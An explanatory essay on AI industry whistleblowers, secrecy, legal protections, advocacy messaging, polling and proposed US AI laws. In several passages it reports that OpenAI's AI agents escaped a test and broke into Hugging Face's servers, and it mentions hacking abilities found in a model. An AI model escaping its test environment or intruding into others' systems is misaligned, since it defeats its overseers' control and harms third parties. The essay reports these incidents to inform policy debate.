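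That reply may be deleted before anyone asks for it. American companies generally have to preserve records only once they expect a lawsuit or an investigation, and many set staff chats to delete automatically. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours during an antitrust case, when it should have kept them. SB 53 requires companies to keep the full text of the safety documents they redact, but it has no similar rule for conversations about whether to release a model.

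## Can AI employees and reporters bring out what companies know?

AI employees and reporters can bring out what companies know, but so far employees have brought out many warnings and few records. The best-known documents that OpenAI staff have brought out were about how the company kept former employees quiet, not about its products. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees who tell officials about a severe danger. Americans who give documents to reporters still have very little protection.

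### The price of criticising OpenAI

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had promised. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting the effects of AI, refused, though he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

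Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents containing the clause and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them, but his denial now looked weak. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. Critics rarely win a change this quickly. It helped that OpenAI would lose almost nothing by dropping the clause, and that employees it wanted to keep were angry too.

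In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after that channel had failed.

The Washington Post reported in July that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They said the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for doing so. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make them.

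That October OpenAI published the policy. According to OpenAI, it prohibits retaliation and lets staff go to agencies such as the commission and California's attorney general. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of it was public relations. Some of it may be, but employees can still point to a written promise if the company breaks it.

### A resignation seen 100 million times

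In 2026, several employees left AI companies and explained why. Global News reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February, the same week as OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and three senators with very different views on AI backed the same bill.

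Coxon disclosed almost nothing that Anthropic had hidden. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he gave a forecast and an opinion, not evidence of wrongdoing.

Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this resignation differed from earlier ones with similar warnings because two current Anthropic employees publicly backed the researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more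 concerned.

Statements like these would have devastated a cigarette company if its scientists had made them in 1960. They did less damage to Anthropic because its executives had said publicly for years that AI could be catastrophic. Critics could only ask why Anthropic kept developing AI, and it has long answered that a less careful company would otherwise develop powerful AI first.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October may prove more useful to critics. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI worked by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing. OpenAI said it continues to improve its safety measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying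 the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. If a court has to decide whether one of those reports was misleading, he could testify about what the drafts contained and who changed them.

### Fired for talking to the reviewer?

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised the allegation that the three had passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation.

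Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

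OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say what they had shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's reply to the claim that safety staff will now be afraid to speak. But a researcher who can't tell exactly why three colleagues were fired will probably say less to METR next time.

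### Dangerous but legal

American employers can generally fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower statutes make exceptions, and each statute has its own rules about who is protected, what they may report and to whom. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that some federal statutes protect only people who report violations of law, while others also cover reports of dangerous conditions that break no rule.

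The difference matters a great deal because few laws say what an AI model must not be able to do. Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives novices real help with making a nerve agent, and her managers release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, a statute that covers only reports of lawbreaking does not protect her. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* complained that AI staff had to rely on patchy state laws or present their worries as matters for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The tester would have to argue that the company had misled investors about the danger, much as Frances Haugen's lawyers did with Facebook. That is easier once the company is publicly listed, because federal law then protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, even to a supervisor.

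California's SB 53 closes part of the gap. It protects the tester if her job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. She can also report a breach of SB 53. If the company punishes her, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

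| Law | Who can use it? | Dangers that break no law? | Going to the press? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who work on critical safety risks | Yes, if catastrophic | No | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | No | Bill, in committee |
| EU whistleblower directive, as extended to the AI Act | Workers, contractors and job applicants | Mostly no | Sometimes | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |

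SB 53 would probably not have protected an OpenAI investigator who called the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter over her managers' objections, because the shooting fell below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 also doesn't cover a conversation with METR, because METR is a private body. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking.

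The federal bill would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers security failures as well as violations of law, and it counts a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety as a violation. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could win back the job and twice the lost pay. Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported. But by June 2026 the bill had not moved since its introduction. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

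The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 for people with inside knowledge to anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive, unlike the American laws, sometimes protects people who go to the press. They qualify if they reported to the authorities and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive could protect an engineer in Paris or Dublin, but it would do much less for one in San Francisco, because a European rule on retaliation is hard to enforce against an American employer in an American court.

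Officials also have to be able to use the information they receive. In comments to a California working group, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) proposed a dedicated government hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline would reduce companies' risk of leaks to competitors and give whistleblowers more reason to think someone would act on their reports.

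### Knowing whom to call

A right to report does little for employees who don't know about it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 and Anthropic did not, though Anthropic said it would soon share more. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

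*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post, drew on interviews suggesting that many staff don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy. It also warned that having a reporting channel is weak evidence that staff are protected. Companies in the EU must have one, but retaliation still happens there, sometimes by quietly moving the person who complained to another team.

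AIWI designed an anonymous survey to measure this awareness at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, which is a sensible way to keep out impostors. But the survey can't measure how many people stayed away out of fear, and their answers matter most.

AIWI also confidentially connects worried employees with experts. Haugen's case suggests that such help is valuable when it comes early. She contacted a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid before her disclosures, and the group helped her plan the release, raise money and arrange for a public relations firm to secure her old social media accounts. Coxon posted on X, which takes less preparation when there are no documents to protect.

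### What silence is worth

Money may be the strongest pressure on employees to stay quiet. Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who owned 0.001 percent of such a company would have $20 million, most of it on paper until they could sell. Even without a gagging clause, an employee would have a reason to wait until then before speaking out.

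Giving up equity also makes a person's warning more believable. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his, and Axios reported that Coxon gave up his to leave. This is good evidence that they meant what they said, though not that they were right.

Belief in the company's mission can keep employees quiet even when money wouldn't. An employee who thinks her lab is the most careful one may worry that exposing it will help a less careful one. Coxon described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could justify continuing. After years at OpenAI, he had moved to Anthropic only a few months earlier because of its reputation for safety, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS.

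Insiders who move between companies can compare them, but moving also makes their criticism easier for the old employer to dismiss. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, left in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI's defenders could say he was promoting a competitor, though the timing fits just as well with his choosing the employer he thought was safer.

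Employees gain some protection by speaking out in large numbers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The companies could not easily fire that many people they had spent years recruiting. But a large group can sign a general demand much more easily than it can hand over a particular file.

### Who pays for the reporting?

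Most of the work with insiders has come from a handful of newsrooms, including Vox, the Washington Post, Reuters, Mother Jones and the Wall Street Journal, where Ramkumar works.

Several of these outlets also take money from the companies they cover. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the Journal, licensed its articles to OpenAI in a deal that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media and The Atlantic announced deals with OpenAI the same month. Publishers that depend on such payments might cover the companies that pay them less critically.

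There is little sign so far that publishers' deals with OpenAI have softened their coverage, though outsiders can't see which stories editors decided not to pursue. The Journal's most damaging stories about OpenAI came after News Corp's deal, The Atlantic published Robinson's essay, and Vox exposed the exit agreements less than two weeks before its owner's deal became public. OpenAI's payments of about $50 million a year are roughly half a percent of News Corp's revenue. The risk is greater for a small publisher that would have to lay off staff without the money, or for any publisher whose deal is up for renewal.

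A news outlet can also have a conflict of interest that favors negative coverage. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in the company looking bad.

Philanthropists pay for some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer and gives fellowships to reporters, who have worked at NBC News and other outlets. Its funders have included the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, both of which also fund campaigns or research on AI safety. Tarbell says its funders have no say over coverage. Even if that is true, the funding can still bias which subjects get covered, since donors who worry about catastrophe are more likely to pay for reporting on it. Newsrooms can at least disclose the grants alongside the articles, as they can with licensing deals.

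### A deputy at dinner time

OpenAI has also used discovery against its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

A sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin works for Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53. In an account that thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, heard about his subpoena from a roommate. Johnston's group had published a 50-page report on the company's history.

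Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind the critics. Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also said that having a sheriff serve papers was normal practice and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk's money. But a request about payments and contacts would have covered that, and it is hard to see why OpenAI needed everything Calvin had written privately about a state bill for a dispute over its non-profit mission. Some inside the company also had doubts. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, posted that he was possibly risking his career to say "this doesn't seem great".

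Johnston replied that his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if asked. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he says insurers refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena. That might force an organisation with one employee to close, though a large charity could survive it.

The demands may also frighten sources. Johnston's subpoena asked for his communications with journalists. An OpenAI employee thinking of talking to a campaign group now has to consider that the company might obtain the messages. Newspapers can often invoke laws that protect their sources, but whether a campaign group could is less certain.

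OpenAI's foundation could become one of the country's richest sources of charitable money, and all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes the unease this has caused. Groups that hope for a grant have another reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

### Are a few rich donors behind it?

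The suspicion about Musk is part of a broader charge that wealthy people direct the AI safety movement. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had financed a programme that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics added that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which might gain from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The programme and Open Philanthropy denied that the money bought influence over the fellows' work.

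Moskovitz and Tuna can have influence without giving orders, because when one source pays for much of a field, people who want to work in it learn which subjects attract grants. But the charge of funder influence fits some critics much better than others. The families suing OpenAI know what happened to their children without a foundation telling them, and Coxon lost money by speaking.

Two conservative outlets have made a different accusation that is easy to confuse with the first. Johnson (2026), in *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*, alleged that an American living in Shanghai was using non-profits to stir up opposition to AI and data centres for China's benefit. Crozier (2026), in *Activist network wants you scared of AI*, described groups that had added AI to their complaints about capitalism and the American military. Both articles are about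 left-wing activists, not the organisations that campaign over catastrophic AI risk.

The industry has donors too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

As with the attacks on Haugen, such charges matter less when people can check the evidence. Anyone could read the clause in OpenAI's papers and see Altman's signature below it. When a resignation letter predicts disaster, its credibility depends much more on what readers think of its author.

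## Can evidence of present harm support warnings of catastrophe?

Evidence of present harm can support warnings of catastrophe, but it does so better when the harm and the predicted catastrophe have the same cause. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal boy, that is evidence of how much care its maker takes, but much weaker evidence that a future model could escape its maker's control. When an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers, that is evidence both of how much care its maker takes and that a future model could escape control.

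Critics of Ford, the cigarette companies and Facebook could point to people who had already been hurt. AI safety advocates can do this too, but their gravest warning is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so there is no injured plaintiff and no jury can decide what caused it. Legislators and regulators can act in advance, so advocates have to persuade them and voters with smaller harms, forecasts or the companies' own words.

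### From one harm to another

Advocates have some reason to start with harms that people already know about. If the families suing OpenAI prove that its executives overruled a safety team, which the company denies, people will have grounds to doubt OpenAI's judgement about larger dangers. Parents' groups can bring in supporters from both parties. Congress might also create a regulator to check chatbots and later give it more responsibilities.

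The objection is that a limit on teenagers' use of chatbots does nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. Politicians who pass such a limit may feel they have dealt with AI. People's anger about one harm may also not extend to others. Waging Nonviolence (2025) described protests over particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, as scattered and local, with no larger movement to connect them.

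Suppose a voter thinks an AI company is equally likely to heed or ignore its safety staff. She puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent if it heeds them and 2 percent if it ignores them, so her overall estimate is 1.5 percent. Then a court finds that executives overruled the safety staff about a violent user, and she becomes 90 percent sure that the company ignores them. Her estimate rises to 1.9 percent. More evidence of this kind can't raise her estimate above 2 percent, because it concerns the company and not the technology. To change the 1 and 2 percent figures, she needs to learn what the models can do and whether anyone can control them.

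### Do the two worries compete?

For years, critics complained that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harms already happening. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some critics added that the distraction suited technology companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment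 and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe and about as serious if they happened.

The paper's title is stronger than its results justify. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

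People can worry about present harms and catastrophe at once, but a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also mainly tested whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms, whereas advocates need to know whether learning about a present harm makes people take catastrophe more seriously.

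### Extinction comes last

Extinction does badly when researchers compare messages that might move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They showed each person four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though a weapon made with AI's help could also cause a catastrophe. Extinction messages may therefore do badly more because the disaster is hard to picture than because it is so large.

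A forced choice ranks messages without measuring the size of their effects, so even the winning message might persuade hardly anyone to sign a petition. The researchers are also advocates, and the result fits their case for campaigning on everyday harms.

A British trial had a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, reports scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. These are index scores, so they don't mean that seven times as many people would act over the environment as over extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

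Neither test covers a campaign that starts with a familiar harm and builds up to a warning of catastrophe. A research firm tried this approach in the summer of 2026.

### An incident works better than an authority

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to rate a script as they listened. The script started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to catastrophe and the case for regulation. In July, the script's evidence for catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

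In August the firm used the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face instead of the three executives. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that participants stopped dismissing warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

The July script already contained the familiar harms, and they weren't enough to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. An incident that resembled the catastrophe on a small scale seems to have been more convincing. But the firm gave no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, in August it added an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may explain some of the improvement.

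Another of the firm's findings may be more useful to a campaign. In July, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A parent who wants incident reports because of what a chatbot told her son would also be supporting a rule that helps with larger dangers.

### Eight in ten want human control

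Catastrophe looks like a stronger issue in polls from the autumn of 2026 than in the message tests. In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both.

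People could call every item on that list important, though, while the message tests made them choose. "Human control" may also make some people think of a car or a customer-service line rather than extinction. Or opinion may have changed after a summer of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in a poll shortly before the November elections opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

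The wording of a question can greatly affect poll results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls in which between 55 and 77 percent said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop "until their safety can be evaluated". A week earlier, CBS News had asked about speed without that condition and got 55 percent overall and only 41 percent among Republicans.

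### Twenty groups sign a letter

Child-safety groups and AI safety groups have already worked together. On September 16, 2026, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government rather than the companies. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Common Sense Media, which advises parents about children's media; the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group; and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk.

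The signatories argued from present harm to future danger. They wrote that AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again" by selling products that endangered users, and so could not be trusted to set the rules for more powerful systems. They mentioned extra rules for children's chatbots only near the end, among other measures they said deserved attention. In this case, the children's groups had joined a campaign about catastrophe. But signing a letter commits a group to little, and nobody yet knows what the children's groups or the catastrophe campaigners would give up if Congress offered only half of what they want.

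They also share an interest in stopping Congress from overriding state laws (pre-emption). The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's focus on catastrophic risk. But ArcaMax reported that he opposed pre-emption because states had done far more than the bill would on matters such as child safety. He may have overstated the threat to child-safety laws, since a clause about model development might leave many of them in place, though Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also considered the clause sweeping.

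### Could a chatbot regulator stop a dangerous model?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by suicides linked to chatbots will also help prevent catastrophes. Independent audits, testing before release and protection for whistleblowers could serve both purposes. An auditor would need one test for whether a model encourages self-harm and another for whether it can help make a pathogen, but might use the same legal power to demand access for both. The researchers concede that a campaign for such laws could get no further than age limits or parental controls.

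The post on extinction cites Britain as a precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, her father campaigned for tighter rules, and Parliament eventually passed the Online Safety Act, which covered far more than such posts. But the law is still about online services, and it gave the regulator, Ofcom, no power to keep a dangerous AI model off the market. The older American cases are no more encouraging. Congress created the car-safety regulator before the Pinto existed, and the new power it gave the FDA in 2009 covered only tobacco.

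Legislators can also deal with the two dangers separately. In the autumn of 2025, California enacted its law on companion chatbots and SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, within about two weeks of each other. That counts against the fear that laws on one danger must crowd out laws on the other, at least in a legislature that passes hundreds of bills a year, far more than Congress does.

### What did voters object to?

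AI was prominent in the November 2026 elections, but mostly because of data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Opponents of data centres complained mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution, which are present harms but have little to do with chatbots or extinction.

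Commentators disagree about whether AI contributed to the Democrats' large victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credited voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim could still be right, because voters can call something a major factor in a choice they would have made anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters were thinking of catastrophe.

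Political funds that favour stricter rules for AI spent $44.4 million, while funds on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Two of the funds favouring stricter rules opposed a total of eleven candidates, all of whom lost. In such a lopsided year, this may owe more to which candidates the funds chose to oppose than to their advertisements.

### The bills before Congress

A month after the election, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Bills on children and chatbots have mostly moved separately. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported that a House subcommittee had advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some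 covering chatbots.

| Proposal | What it would do | Which harms? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mainly catastrophe, but its liability rule could cover smaller harms |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Mainly catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Set up evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Mainly catastrophe |
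| Children's online safety bills | Require more disclosure or checks on users' ages | Present harm |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to joining the two subjects. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would seem to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It would fit a suicide less well, because the person who died was the user rather than a third party.

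Some legislators work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one bill to ban companion chatbots for minors and another to have the Department of Energy test advanced models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

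The three frontier proposals suggest that Congress is concerned with more than children's safety. But there is little basis for crediting the chatbot lawsuits with them, since the proposals also followed a summer of alarming incidents and an election in which data centres were a major issue. None of the three has become law, and bills that clear committee often go no further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

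### When the company gives the warning

Critics of the cigarette companies gained a great deal by exposing what executives had denied, but AI executives have denied much less. In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI also argued openly for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to moderate its pace. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since asked for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

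Some critics regard warnings of AI catastrophe as a kind of advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that these warnings increase hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

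Other critics take the warnings at face value and accuse the companies of recklessness, rather than deceit, for continuing. Developers usually answer, as Anthropic does, that less careful rivals would carry on if they stopped, so only rules that bind everyone would help. President Trump made that answer easier to give in September, when he rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Companies can now say that they asked for restraint and the government refused.

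Critics may do better to compare what executives say with what they pay for. Gage reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to the political fund Leading the Future, whose backers want one federal law to replace the states' rules. Brockman could reply that he prefers one good national law to fifty different ones, and critics could check that claim against the federal bills the fund supports or opposes. An internal email in which a company planned to defeat a rule it had praised in public would be much closer than the donation to what the tobacco documents revealed.

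A developer's account of its own product can also change the debate in Washington. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found hacking abilities in its Mythos model, which is more specific than a chief executive's general warning. Bullock dates a remarkable shift to that announcement, most noticeable among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks. The timing doesn't prove that the announcement caused the shift, but it fits the focus groups, where conservatives responded to an incident after three executives' warnings had failed to persuade them.
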